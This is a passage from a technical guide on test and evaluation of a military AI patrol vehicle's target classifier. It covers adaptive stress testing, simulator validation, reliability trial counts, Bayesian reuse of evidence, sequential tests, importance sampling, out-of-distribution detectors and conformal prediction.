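score = sum of log *p* over all steps, plus *R* if the run ended in failure, or minus *d* if it did not

Here *p* is the likelihood of each disturbance, *R* is a fixed reward and *d* is the miss distance, or how close the aircraft came to each other. The program uses the miss distance to compare how close two safe runs came to a collision, so it can improve its search before it has found any failure. In further runs, it returns more often to sequences that scored well but still tries some that it has explored less.

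The likelihood term keeps the search away from useless failures. A driver can nearly always cause a crash by swerving into the oncoming lane at the last moment, and no software could prevent it. A sequence that leads to failure through two independent events, each with a probability of one in 20, has a probability of one in 400. It scores higher than a sequence that leads to failure through a single event with a probability of one in 10,000. Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying probabilities.

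The study defined a failure as a near-collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. For two-aircraft encounters, the researchers drew 100 starting positions from a statistical model of US radar data and ran 2,000 simulations from each. They found a near-collision from 18 of the 100 starting positions. For three aircraft, they started the planes on a circle, all heading for the centre, and ran 1,000 simulations from each of 100 starts, which produced 25 near-collisions. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with equal computing time found none.

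Some failures had a clear cause. In several two-aircraft cases, the planes crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded to the first warning, so the manoeuvre brought them closer together. In some three-aircraft cases, each plane received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three followed the same climb rate towards the same point. The ACAS X developers already knew of that fault and were working on it, but finding it again from a sealed file is still good evidence that the method works.

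The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and then searched for the worst outcome, so the 18% is not an accident rate. In ordinary simulation of about six million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had near-collisions in about 0.017%, compared with 0.022% for the older system, TCAS. The other 82 starts do not count as safe because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the program may have missed a failure.

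They also ran the search on two systems at once, rewarding it when one failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions in each direction, they found 28 near-collisions that only ACAS X suffered and 39 that only TCAS suffered. Developers could compare an old and a retrained classifier in the same way. This would be useful because retraining may change the limits within which the classifier works. As the Department of Defense observes in its AI guidebook, rapid changes to a system make it harder to generalise from any particular test.

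### When the simulation is wrong

The aircraft simulator could have hidden failures because its sensors had no noise and its simulated pilots obeyed every instruction perfectly after a fixed delay. But it probably exaggerated how often pilots would manoeuvre suddenly into danger, because it omitted the early alerts that make real pilots aware of nearby traffic. The researchers could judge these effects because they knew the simulator's assumptions, so a commander would need to be given those assumptions along with the number of failures.

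To validate a simulation, testers check that it is close enough to reality for a stated use. A simulator with an accurate map and crude imagery might be good enough to check that the patrol vehicle turns back at a boundary. But if it draws dust as an even grey haze, it would be no good for testing recognition in dust, because real dust moves in plumes that hide part of a tank and leave the rest visible. Approval for the boundary test should not carry over to the recognition test.

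The basic method is to run the same conditions in simulation and on the range, then compare the results. The Department of Defense advises testers to compare the variability as well as the average. Suppose a vehicle's average recognition distance is 800 m in both, but the standard deviation is 50 m in simulation and 160 m on the range. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the vehicle falls short of 600 m in about one in 32,000 simulated runs and about 11% of runs on the range. Testers who compared only the averages would miss this difference.

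The live runs in this comparison must be different from those the engineers used to adjust the simulator. A simulator with enough adjustable settings can reproduce almost any 20 runs it was adjusted to match and still predict the twenty-first badly.

Errors in a simulator's physics can be as serious as errors in its images. A vehicle braking from 40 km/h on a dry road, with a friction coefficient of 0.7, stops in about 9 m. On wet clay the coefficient might be 0.35, which doubles the distance to 18 m. A simulator that uses the dry value everywhere would record a safe stop for an obstacle 12 m ahead, but on wet clay the real vehicle would hit it.

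Step 5 of the boundary search, the live confirmation, catches only some of these errors. If testers take only the simulated failures to the range, they will learn which of those were false but miss the conditions in which the simulator wrongly recorded a pass. False passes are more dangerous because those conditions end up inside the approved envelope. The team therefore also has to test some simulated successes live, particularly near the edge.

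Searching also makes the simulator's errors matter more. A program that looks for the lowest score will exploit any flaw that lowers it, such as a graphics fault that makes a tank vanish for one frame. It also concentrates on unusual conditions, where the team probably has the least live data for comparison. The team can partly address this by varying the uncertain parts of the simulation, such as friction and camera noise, across their plausible values. The Department of Defense recommends a similar technique, automatic domain randomisation, for generating test scenes. A failure that appears at every plausible value is a good candidate for a live trial, while one that appears only at a single value may be a quirk of the software, though the team has to judge which values are plausible.

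### An enemy who ignores the envelope

An enemy who learns a weapon's declared operating limits will try to push it outside them, so declaring them might seem pointless. Methods that rank failures by how likely they are to occur naturally may also be unsuitable for war.

Much of this is true, and it should change how testers search. In adaptive stress testing, the likelihood of a disturbance comes from a model of ordinary events. An enemy is very unlikely to cover a tank with a net of exactly the wrong pattern by accident, but quite likely to do it once he knows that it works. For enemy actions, testers could replace the likelihood term with an estimate of the money, time or exposure each action requires, so that the ways to defeat the vehicle that require the least score highest. They would also need people to play the enemy, since a search program can try only the disturbances that somebody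 has built into the simulator.

The envelope is still needed despite this objection, because the enemy can push the vehicle into bad conditions whether or not anyone has written the limits down. With a written envelope, the operator at least has a basis for recognising that this has happened, and the vehicle has a specified response that testers can check. For the patrol vehicle, testers would make smoke on the range and time how long the vehicle takes to warn the operator and stop labelling objects.

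The Department of Defense would accept weaker evidence about the AI itself if the vehicle carries a validated monitor that intervenes when conditions exceed its tolerances. This makes sense only if the monitor can detect what the enemy has done. A visibility sensor, for example, would respond to smoke but not to a painted pattern that fools the classifier on a clear day.

An army has good reason to keep the exact limits secret, but they will not stay secret if the enemy can watch the vehicle at work. If the enemy can push the vehicle outside those limits with a cheap net, it may have little value in that war, however well it performs within them. The army should find this out before it buys several hundred.

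## How many trials are enough

Once testers have defined an operating envelope, the army will want to know how often the vehicle fails inside it. A vehicle that misses one tank in ten would still succeed in twenty out of twenty drives about 12% of the time, so a perfect result doesn't rule out a failure rate that high. The number of drives needed depends on how low a failure rate the team wants to show and how sure it wants to be.

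The team first has to decide what counts as a trial and a failure. ASTM (2021), an industrial standards body, defines reliability as the probability that a system will work for a given time or amount of use "under specified conditions". For the patrol vehicle, a trial might be one drive past a tank inside the envelope, and a failure would be ending the drive without reporting the tank. Each drive is only one trial, even though the camera may take thousands of images.

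### The zero-failure test

The simplest plan is a zero-failure test, which the vehicle passes only if it completes a set number of trials without failing. If it succeeds in each trial with probability *R*, and no trial affects another, it succeeds in all *n* trials with probability *R*ⁿ. The team chooses the reliability *R* it needs to show and its confidence *C*, then makes *n* large enough that a vehicle with a reliability of only *R* would rarely pass:

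*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, so *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln *R*

To show 90% reliability at 95% confidence, *R*ⁿ must be 5% or less. Since 0.9²⁸ is 5.2% and 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%, the team needs 29 trials. The table gives the number of trials needed for 95% confidence and the range time they take, using the earlier figures of 20 minutes a run and ten hours a day.

| Reliability to show | Trials, no failures allowed | Days on the range | Trials, one failure allowed |
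|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 1 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 2 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 10 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 100 | 4,742 |

Demonstrating a failure rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many trials. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR 417.309* (2011) applied the standard in the last row to the flight safety systems of rockets, but it required an analysis rather than thousands of launches.

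The 95% means that a vehicle with a reliability of 90% or worse would pass all 29 trials less than one time in twenty. The probability that a vehicle that has passed is more than 90% reliable may be higher or lower than 95%, because it also depends on how many of the vehicles the army tests are unreliable.

By the same formula, after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the exact limits as 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. Fewer trials are needed at a lower confidence level. For learned control software, *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 failure-free runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, compared with 59 at 95%.

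If the plan permits one failure, the team adds the probability of exactly one failure to the formula:

*R*ⁿ + *n*(1 − *R*)*R*ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − *C*

This takes nearly 60% more trials, but it is less likely to reject a good vehicle. A vehicle with a true reliability of 99.9%, which fails a tenth as often as a 99% requirement allows, would still fail the 299-trial test 26% of the time, but the 473-trial test only 8% of the time. *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, from Britain's Safety and Reliability Society, describes this as a risk to the supplier, while the customer runs the opposite risk of accepting bad equipment. Removing both risks would require an infinitely long test.

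The team has to decide before testing starts how many failures to permit. Suppose it plans 299 trials with no failures permitted, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 473 trials, the number it would have planned if it had permitted one failure from the start. A vehicle with exactly 99% reliability now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

A contractor whose vehicle barely meets a requirement needs more trials to prove it than one whose vehicle meets it easily. If 4% of trials fail and the limit is 5%, the team needs more than 800 trials to show at 90% confidence that the vehicle meets the limit.

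### Trials that are not independent

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but 30 drives on one range in one day share the light, the dust, the tanks and the crew. A rough correction from survey statistics is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials in a batch and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them. With 30 drives a day and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 6.8, so 299 drives provide about as much evidence as 44 independent ones. That is enough to show a reliability of about 93%, rather than the 99% the army believed it had shown.

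Robotics researchers have begun to account for trials that are not independent of each other. The benchmark *LEAF* (2026) measures whether AI-controlled robots detect and correct their own failures. Its 120 test cases are three variants each of 40 tasks, so its statistical comparisons between models group the results by task. Testers on a military range could similarly group results by day or location. Testing more vehicles with the same software adds little information, since they tend to fail together.

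*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several further reasons why software may fail in clusters. Inputs that cause failures tend to lie close together, so a system that drifts into such a region stays there for a while. A first failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely.

They found that if an assessor has some doubt that tests are independent, a long run of failure-free tests can first raise confidence in a system and eventually lower it. In their example, the assessor began 75% confident that the system failed at most once in 100,000 demands and wanted to show that it failed at most once in 10,000. Even a system that fails only once in 100,000 demands should fail at some point in several hundred thousand tests. When it never does, other explanations become more likely, for example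 that the tests are too easy or that the scoring misses failures. This reversal does not occur if the assessor thinks the software might have no faults, but nobody can plausibly believe that of an image classifier.

Few range tests will be long enough for this to happen. The team should still spread its trials over many days, places and crews, and occasionally slip in a known failure to check that the scoring detects it.

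### A system that changes, and an enemy who chooses

A trial count applies to only one version of the software. If the contractor retrains the classifier every two weeks, the crew has ten working days with each version, which is just enough time for 299 drives but far too little for 2,995. Adding up drives from ten versions doesn't give a valid count for any of them. The Department of Defense warns in its autonomy guidebook that test results for systems that keep learning after delivery are only a snapshot.

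To use results from successive versions, the guidebook suggests plotting failures over time, fitting a reliability growth curve and predicting when the system will be good enough. This helps in deciding whether to give a project another year. But the guidebook notes that most such models don't account for changes in the environment, and testers can't tell from a curve fitted to past improvements whether the latest update broke something.

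The trials must also include each condition about as often as the vehicle will meet it, since the overall figure depends on the mix, as it did with the dusty images. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes a model of the operating conditions that includes the probability of each. Testers can use it to draw a representative set of cases or to reweight existing results. The paper's worked example is an automatic train, whose operator can measure how often it rains on the line.

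An army has no such statistics for the next war, and its enemy will deliberately change how often each condition occurs. Suppose the vehicle always misses tanks under one kind of netting, which appears in one test drive in 1,000. The vehicle has a 74% chance of passing the 299-trial test, yet it will miss every tank if the enemy puts that netting on all of them. Running more random trials is a slow way to deal with this, so it is better for testers to limit the reliability claim to a stated list of countermeasures and let the people playing the enemy look for others.

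### Using earlier evidence

Testers rarely start without data. By the time the vehicle reaches an operational test, the contractor has driven it for months and simulated it for longer. The Department of Defense tells testers in its operational testing manual to make maximum use of all relevant data, including contractors' tests and simulation. The team can do this with Bayesian statistics. Before the test, it expresses what it believes about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates that distribution with each result.

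Suppose the vehicle has completed 1,000 simulated drives without a failure, and the team counts each as a tenth of a live drive. If the team otherwise starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, it needs 198 live drives without a failure to be 95% sure that the vehicle is at least 99% reliable. Without the simulated drives, it would need about 300. If it counts each simulated drive as two tenths of a live one, it needs 98. At three tenths it needs none, so a small change in judgement would remove the live test.

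*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) identifies heavy dependence on the prior as the main danger of Bayesian inference when tests produce few or no failures. It proposes conservative Bayesian inference instead, in which the assessor states only a few defensible beliefs, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. The method then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the most pessimistic result.

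Pessimistic assumptions make old evidence worth much less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that had operated safely in a city in winter and would now operate there in summer. The assessor was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous, partly because adverse situations made up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios already completed, the winter evidence raised confidence from 84% to 90% that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. More winter evidence would have added little.

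That calculation assumes that the software stayed the same, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. Anyone using it also needs good reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse. An army moving its vehicle from training at home to a war would find that hard to argue.

The value of evidence from past operation also depends on the quality of the records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a safety monitor that can stop a self-driving car. In their hypothetical log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records only that there were four failures, the assessor cannot tell which kind they were. Salako and Muhammad found that even deliberately cautious assumptions about the missing detail could produce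 dangerously optimistic claims. The records also have to show what would have happened without an intervention, because a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the car needed to brake.

### Stopping early

A fixed plan wastes trials when the answer is already clear. In a zero-failure test, the team can at least stop at the first failure, which takes ten trials on average for a vehicle with 90% reliability. A sequential test also lets the team stop early when the vehicle is good.

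Suppose a failure rate of 1% is unacceptable, 0.1% is good, and the team accepts a 5% risk of error in either direction. The smallest fixed plan that keeps both risks within 5% has 628 trials and permits two failures. In the standard sequential plan, the team divides the probability of the results so far for a good vehicle by their probability for an unacceptable one. Each success multiplies this ratio by about 1.009, and each failure divides it by ten. The vehicle passes when the ratio reaches 19 and fails when it drops to 1/19. With no failures it passes after 326 trials, and with one failure after 581. A good vehicle needs roughly 400 trials on average.

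The disadvantage of a sequential test is that mixed results can extend it well beyond 628 trials. SARS notes that a sequential test has a longer maximum length but is shorter on average if the equipment is good. A range officer who has to book the site months ahead may prefer the fixed plan.

The team also has to follow the stopping rule it chose. Checking an ordinary statistical test after each trial and stopping when the result looks favourable produces too many false successes, as *AnyRank* (2026) explains. Recent robotics research provides sequential tests that correct for this repeated checking. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced one that compares two learned robot controllers and can stop once the evidence for either is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that sequential methods saved 25% to 35% of the trials in simulation, or about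 500 to 700 runs. Giving partial credit for a nearly completed task saved even more, because a graded score, like a record of the vehicle's margin, is more informative than a pass or fail.

These newer methods mostly determine which of two controllers is better. They would suit comparing the current classifier with a retrained one, but the better of the two could still be too unreliable to field. All sequential tests also still assume that trials are independent and that the system does not change.

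### Making rare failures common in simulation

Some failures are too rare for live trials to measure. Suppose a tank under camouflage netting, in dust at dusk, appears in one mission in 1,000, and the vehicle being tested fails in 20% of those missions and in no others. It then fails in one mission in 5,000 overall. Even in 10,000 ordinary simulated missions, the team would expect only two failures, and could easily see none or five.

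With importance sampling, the team makes the dangerous combination appear far more often than it would in reality, then corrects for this in the arithmetic:

1. The team sets the simulator to produce the combination in half of the missions, which is 500 times its real frequency.
2. In 10,000 missions, about 5,000 contain it and about 1,000 end in failure.
3. Each failure counts as 1/500, so the 1,000 failures add up to 2.
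4. Dividing 2 by 10,000 gives 0.02%, the correct rate.

The average is the same as in ordinary simulation, but the typical error falls from about 71% of the true rate to about 3%. Ordinary simulation would need more than five million missions to be as precise.

The estimate assumes that the combination really appears in one mission in 1,000. If it appears in one in 100, the estimate is ten times too low, however many missions the team simulates. The simulator must also reproduce how the classifier fails in dust, because the estimate omits any failure that the simulator can't produce. The team must still sample any other conditions in which the vehicle might fail. For combinations that the enemy can arrange, the team can report only the 20%, because the enemy decides how often they occur.

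### Measuring failures and finding them

A team that wants to find faults does not need a random sample. It can use boundary search, a covering array or a sergeant's idea about camouflage, and any failure it finds is real. But the team cannot estimate a failure rate from the results. If the vehicle passes all 14 runs of the covering array from the earlier example, the team cannot use the zero-failure formula to claim a reliability of 81%, because it picked those runs to cover pairs of settings and ignored how often each would occur. Wiesbrock makes this criticism of combinatorial testing for learned systems in general.

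Mixing the two kinds of trial can make the measured failure rate misleading. Hard cases chosen to break the vehicle make the rate look worse than it would be in ordinary use, while adding hundreds of easy drives to reach 299 trials makes it look better. The team therefore needs to record why it ran each trial as well as the result.

Searching for faults first can also save trials. A failure during a zero-failure test wastes the trials already run, because engineers then change the software and the count returns to zero. Salako and Zhao describe this procedure for nuclear protection systems, where engineers take the system offline after a failure, fix it and begin a new series of demands. For the patrol vehicle, the order that uses the fewest trials is to search for faults, repair them, freeze the software and then start counting.

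## Inputs unlike the training data

The failure rate from trials is valid only for inputs like those in the trials. In the field, the patrol vehicle will also meet out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the training data in ways that make the classifier's measured performance a poor guide. Researchers call this change in the data "distribution shift". Testers have to find out how much accuracy the classifier loses under distribution shift and whether the vehicle can detect unfamiliar inputs.

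The classifier's own confidence is a poor guide to this. For each image, the classifier calculates a score, called a logit, for every class it knows. A formula called softmax then turns the logits (*z*) into confidences (*p*) that add up to 100%:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the vehicle's classifier is trained on tanks, trucks and buses, and an image of a tank gives logits of 6, 2 and 1. Its confidence in "tank" is 97.6%. An image of a combine harvester might give 3, −1 and −2. All three logits are lower, which suggests that no class fits well, but softmax depends only on the differences between them, so the confidence in "tank" is still 97.6%.

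An experimental Air Force target recogniser had worked with a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. In a test that Military Times dates to 2021, it was given images from a second sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%, Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

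### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

A familiar tank may appear in new conditions, such as snow, or from a new angle. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, list differences in road networks, resolution, lighting and camera angle among the factors that make software worse at finding vehicles from the air. In infrared images, contrast can also reverse, because a tank may be hotter than the road at night and cooler than it on a summer afternoon. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) points out that the relative temperatures of different classes of object change with the surroundings.

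The classifier can be confidently wrong in new conditions because it has learned the background along with the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this with synthetic aperture radar, which can image the ground in any weather, day or night. In one experiment, Shaya took MSTAR, a public set of 1990s radar images of ten military vehicles, and blanked out everything except a narrow frame of ground at the edge of each image. A modern network trained on these frames named the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Other researchers had warned of this weakness in MSTAR in 2004.

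A newer radar image dataset, ATRNet-STAR, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya trained a network on the two simplest scenes. It scored 96.8% on other images from those scenes, but 22.8% on the remaining three. Removing the background from the training and test images raised the score on those three to 30.8%. A model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images scored 16.8% on the same three scenes.

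Accuracy also fell as the test angle moved further from the training angles, averaging 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. It fell further when only some classes lacked training images at the test angle. In one experiment, 30 classes had training images at that angle and ten had them only at an angle 45° away. Accuracy on those ten was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no class had training images at the test angle, and the network mislabeled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30 classes. Armies are likely to have similar gaps, since they can photograph their own vehicles from every side but have few pictures of the enemy's. Their classifiers might therefore label enemy vehicles as friendly.

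The vehicle may also meet a kind of object that was not in the training data. The classifier learns to tell apart the classes on its list, so it may use only the features that distinguish a tank from a truck or a bus. A self-propelled howitzer has tracks, a turret and a long gun, and would probably get a high score as a tank. Systems that locate objects before labelling them can also overlook a new object, so the benchmark *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) counts both mislabelled and overlooked objects.

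Sensor faults can hide a target while leaving the rest of the image looking normal. If mud covers the part of the lens where a tank would appear, the classifier may report an empty road with high confidence. When the video freezes, each frame still looks ordinary, so no check on single images can detect the fault. A simple check that successive frames differ would detect it.

In the fourth case, an enemy tries to deceive the classifier. Camouflage can make it miss a target, and *VFACamou* (2026) reports patterns that significantly reduced detection rates while still blending into the surroundings. A decoy is meant to make it detect a target that isn't there. A good inflatable tank gets a high confidence score because it has the features the classifier learned from real tanks, and its image may resemble the training data. The system needs other evidence to expose the decoy, such as whether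 it gives off engine heat. The US manual for operational testers requires live-fire testing to include evasion, its term for deliberate attempts to deceive an AI system.

### The four datasets

That manual, 5000.101, divides the data for an AI model into four datasets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model on it | Developers; testers have access |
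| Validation | Developers check how well the model is learning and adjust its settings | Developers; testers have access |
| Test | Developers and testers measure the finished model | Both |
| Independent test | Testers judge how the model would perform in operations | Testers only |

"Validation" has a narrower meaning here than it does in TEVV.

The validation images come from the same population as the training images, and the test images may too. Developers commonly set aside 10% to 30% of a collection for testing, and a random share of a collection resembles the rest of it. A team with only training, validation and test sets could have reported 96.8% for Shaya's network without discovering the 22.8%. The manual therefore requires the independent dataset to contain both familiar and out-of-distribution samples. Testers measure the loss of accuracy by comparing results on the two.

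The independent dataset must have no instance in common with the other three datasets. This rule is too weak for video, because successive frames are different instances but look almost the same. Shaya avoided random splits because radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are also near-duplicates. Testers should keep all data from some places, days and vehicles out of the training data.

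For the patrol vehicle, the team could build the out-of-distribution part like this:

1. It lists the vehicle types, places, seasons, cameras and angles in the training data. The manual requires data cards, documents that describe how a dataset came about, and these should supply most of the list.
2. It chooses shifts that are missing from the list and grades them on a physical scale where possible, such as visibility in metres or the share of dead pixels. New objects have no such scale, but the team can grade them by how closely they resemble the known classes. *FindMeIfYouCan* calls its grades near, far and farther.
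3. It collects images, changing one factor at a time if it can. If a new site differs in soil, season and camera all at once, nobody can tell which of them caused a loss of accuracy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used vehicle images from campaigns in France and Norway that simulated operational conditions, including bad weather and camouflage.
4. It adds synthetic images of conditions that it cannot stage. For some conditions it should have both real and synthetic images, to check that the classifier performs about equally well on each.
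5. Someone who did not label the images checks the labels.
6. It keeps the set from the developers and adds new cases over time. Once developers have seen detailed results they can train for those cases, so the next version of the model needs new ones.

Step 5 can change the result considerably. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) rechecked a set of images, taken from drones and ground vehicles, for detecting landmines on the surface. The familiar images came from Italy and the shifted ones from the United States. In the shifted set, the labels of the two mine types were swapped. Correcting them raised the average score of one family of models by about 25 percentage points. Without the correction, that difference might have been mistaken for a failure to cope with new surroundings. After the corrections, the best of 35 models on the Italian images was not the best on the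 American ones, so an army that tested only on familiar images could have missed the best model for new surroundings.

The report on the patrol vehicle should give results for each type and degree of shift. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Type of input | Degree | Correct label | Flagged as unfamiliar | Wrong and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | None | 96% | 5% | 3% |
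| New conditions | Light dust | 85% | 12% | 12% |
| New conditions | Thick dust | 42% | 55% | 22% |
| New object | Howitzer, similar to a tank | None possible | 15% | 85% |
| New object | Tractor, unlike any known class | None possible | 90% | 10% |
| Sensor fault | A tenth of the image missing | 90% | 20% | 6% |
| Sensor fault | Half of the image missing | 35% | 97% | 2% |
| Deception | Netting | 60% | 14% | 33% |
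| Deception | Painted pattern | 8% | 6% | 87% |

The last column is the most useful to a commander because it gives the share of mistakes that would reach the unit without warning. Losing half the image reduces accuracy more than netting does, but the detector catches nearly all of the resulting errors.

The choice of labels also limits what such a table can show. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged tanks, trucks, cars and buses into one "vehicle" class to test civilian models on military images. Its scores therefore could not show whether a model would mistake a bus for a tank.

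### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

The flags in the table come from an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how unfamiliar an input is and flags it if the score exceeds a set threshold. Four scores are common, and developers can add any of them to a trained classifier without retraining it.

The simplest is maximum softmax probability, the classifier's highest confidence:

maximum softmax probability = maxᵢ *p*ᵢ

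The detector flags an image if this value is low. It would pass the combine harvester, at 97.6%.

The energy score keeps the information about the size of the logits that softmax discards:

*E* = −log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

A higher energy means a less familiar image. The tank in the example has an energy of −6.02 and the harvester −3.02, so a threshold of −4 would separate them. The threshold works only if unfamiliar objects produce smaller logits, and a howitzer might not.

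The other two scores use the features, a long list of numbers that the network calculates for each image just before the logits. Images of the same class tend to have similar features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new image's features, *f*, are from the nearest class average, *μ*ᵢ. It allows for how widely the features normally vary by means of a covariance matrix, *S*, that all classes share. In its squared form, it is:

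*M* = minᵢ (*f* − *μ*ᵢ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*ᵢ)

Suppose two unrelated features normally vary with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image 2 units from the tank average on only the first feature scores (2/2)² = 1. An image 2 units away on only the second scores (2/0.5)² = 16, and is much more suspicious. The method assumes that each class forms a single oval cluster, and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) cites cases in which the method failed to separate unfamiliar inputs.

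Nearest-neighbour distance needs no assumption about the shape of a class. The detector scales the features of every image to length 1 and measures the distance from the new image to its *k*-th closest reference image, usually one from the training data:

*d* = ‖*f*/‖*f*‖ − *r*₍ₖ₎‖

Here *r*₍ₖ₎ is the scaled feature list of that reference image. To set a threshold, the team calculates the same distance for each reference image and sorts the results. With 10,000 reference images and an intended false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 9,900th smallest distance. However, the vehicle must store the reference features and search them for every image, which *ReMaD* (2026) notes can require substantial computing resources for large datasets.

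None of the four detectors is always best. In tests on ordinary image collections, *TriScore* (2026) found that the energy score made fewer errors than softmax on handwritten digits but more on one set of small photographs. A test team therefore has to compare detectors on its own images and with its own classifier.

### Recent results on aerial, infrared and radar images

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained networks to recognise types of scene in one collection of aerial images, then tested them on another collection with equivalent classes. The smallest network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. They then tried six detectors that examine one image at a time and score how unfamiliar it is. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more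 unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Maximum softmax probability scored 0.72, and Mahalanobis distance, the best of the six, scored 0.77.

The second measure, FPR95, is closer to how a unit would use a detector. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector is right about 95% of one group of images, familiar or unfamiliar, and count how much of the other group it gets wrong. The six detectors got 83% to 88% of that other group wrong, perhaps partly because many of the new images were not very strange. The classifier still labelled 84% of the new images correctly.

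Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEarthSensing*, assembled 157,674 satellite, aerial and infrared images in 189 categories. They trained on satellite images from 94 categories and treated the other 95 as unknown, including 47 chosen for their similarity to known ones. Maximum softmax probability outperformed most of the methods that required additional training. But average performance dropped by about 20% to 30% when the images came from the same kind of sensor under different conditions, and by 30% to 40% when the sensor changed, for example to infrared. The detectors often flagged known categories as unknown. On the patrol vehicle, an alarm in dust could mean either an unfamiliar vehicle or a familiar tank in dust, and the operator could not tell which from the alarm alone.

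Researchers at US Navy and Air Force laboratories asked whether a flag means that the classifier is likely to be wrong. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained 50 networks to recognise ten military vehicles in simulated radar images with heavy added noise. They set a nearest-neighbour detector to flag 1% of familiar images, and examined four of the networks closely:

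| Test images | Flagged | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, at similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, at a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects, or pure noise | 100% | None possible |

The detector worked perfectly on photographs and noise, which a radar classifier should never receive. But it flagged noise-free simulated images far more often than real ones at similar angles, even though the networks labelled the simulated images more accurately. At the steeper angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate, though this set had only 114 images. Rainey and colleagues concluded that their detector was not a good proxy for accuracy.

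The flags could still help an analyst decide which reports to check first. Among the real images at similar angles, all four networks were 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate on flagged images than on the others. But the analyst could not assume that unflagged reports were correct, since up to 24% of them were wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single one, with a guarantee that the set contains the right label at a chosen rate, such as 95%. For the patrol vehicle, it could work like this:

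1. The team takes 999 labelled images that the developers did not use in training.
2. For each image, it calculates an error score of 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the true class.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 950th smallest as the threshold. In general, this is number (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, for *n* images and an error rate of *α*.
4. For a new image, the vehicle reports every class whose error score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, it reports every class with a confidence of at least 20%.

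A clear picture might give only "tank", and a doubtful one "tank or truck". The list shows the classifier's uncertainty, which a single label does not. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the classifier is, although an inaccurate one will produce long lists.

The guarantee requires the new image and the 999 others to be exchangeable, which means every order of the 1,000 images would have been equally likely. This is true if the team draws all of them at random from one collection, but not if the 999 come from a dry range and the new one from a muddy field, or if an enemy chooses what the camera sees. For a new kind of object, the right label is not on the list, so no set can contain it. Even with familiar images, the 95% is an average, so the rate on dusty images could be much lower.

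A team can use the same idea to set the threshold of an out-of-distribution detector. It counts how many of the *n* calibration images score as at least as unfamiliar as the new image, adds 1 and divides by *n* + 1. Flagging images for which the result is 0.05 or less keeps the false alarm rate to 5%, as long as the familiar images are exchangeable with the calibration set. This doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar images the detector will catch. In the radar experiment, where the threshold was based on a similar principle, the false alarm rate was close to the intended 1% on images with the same noise, but 48% to 92% on images without it.

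### Why most alarms are false

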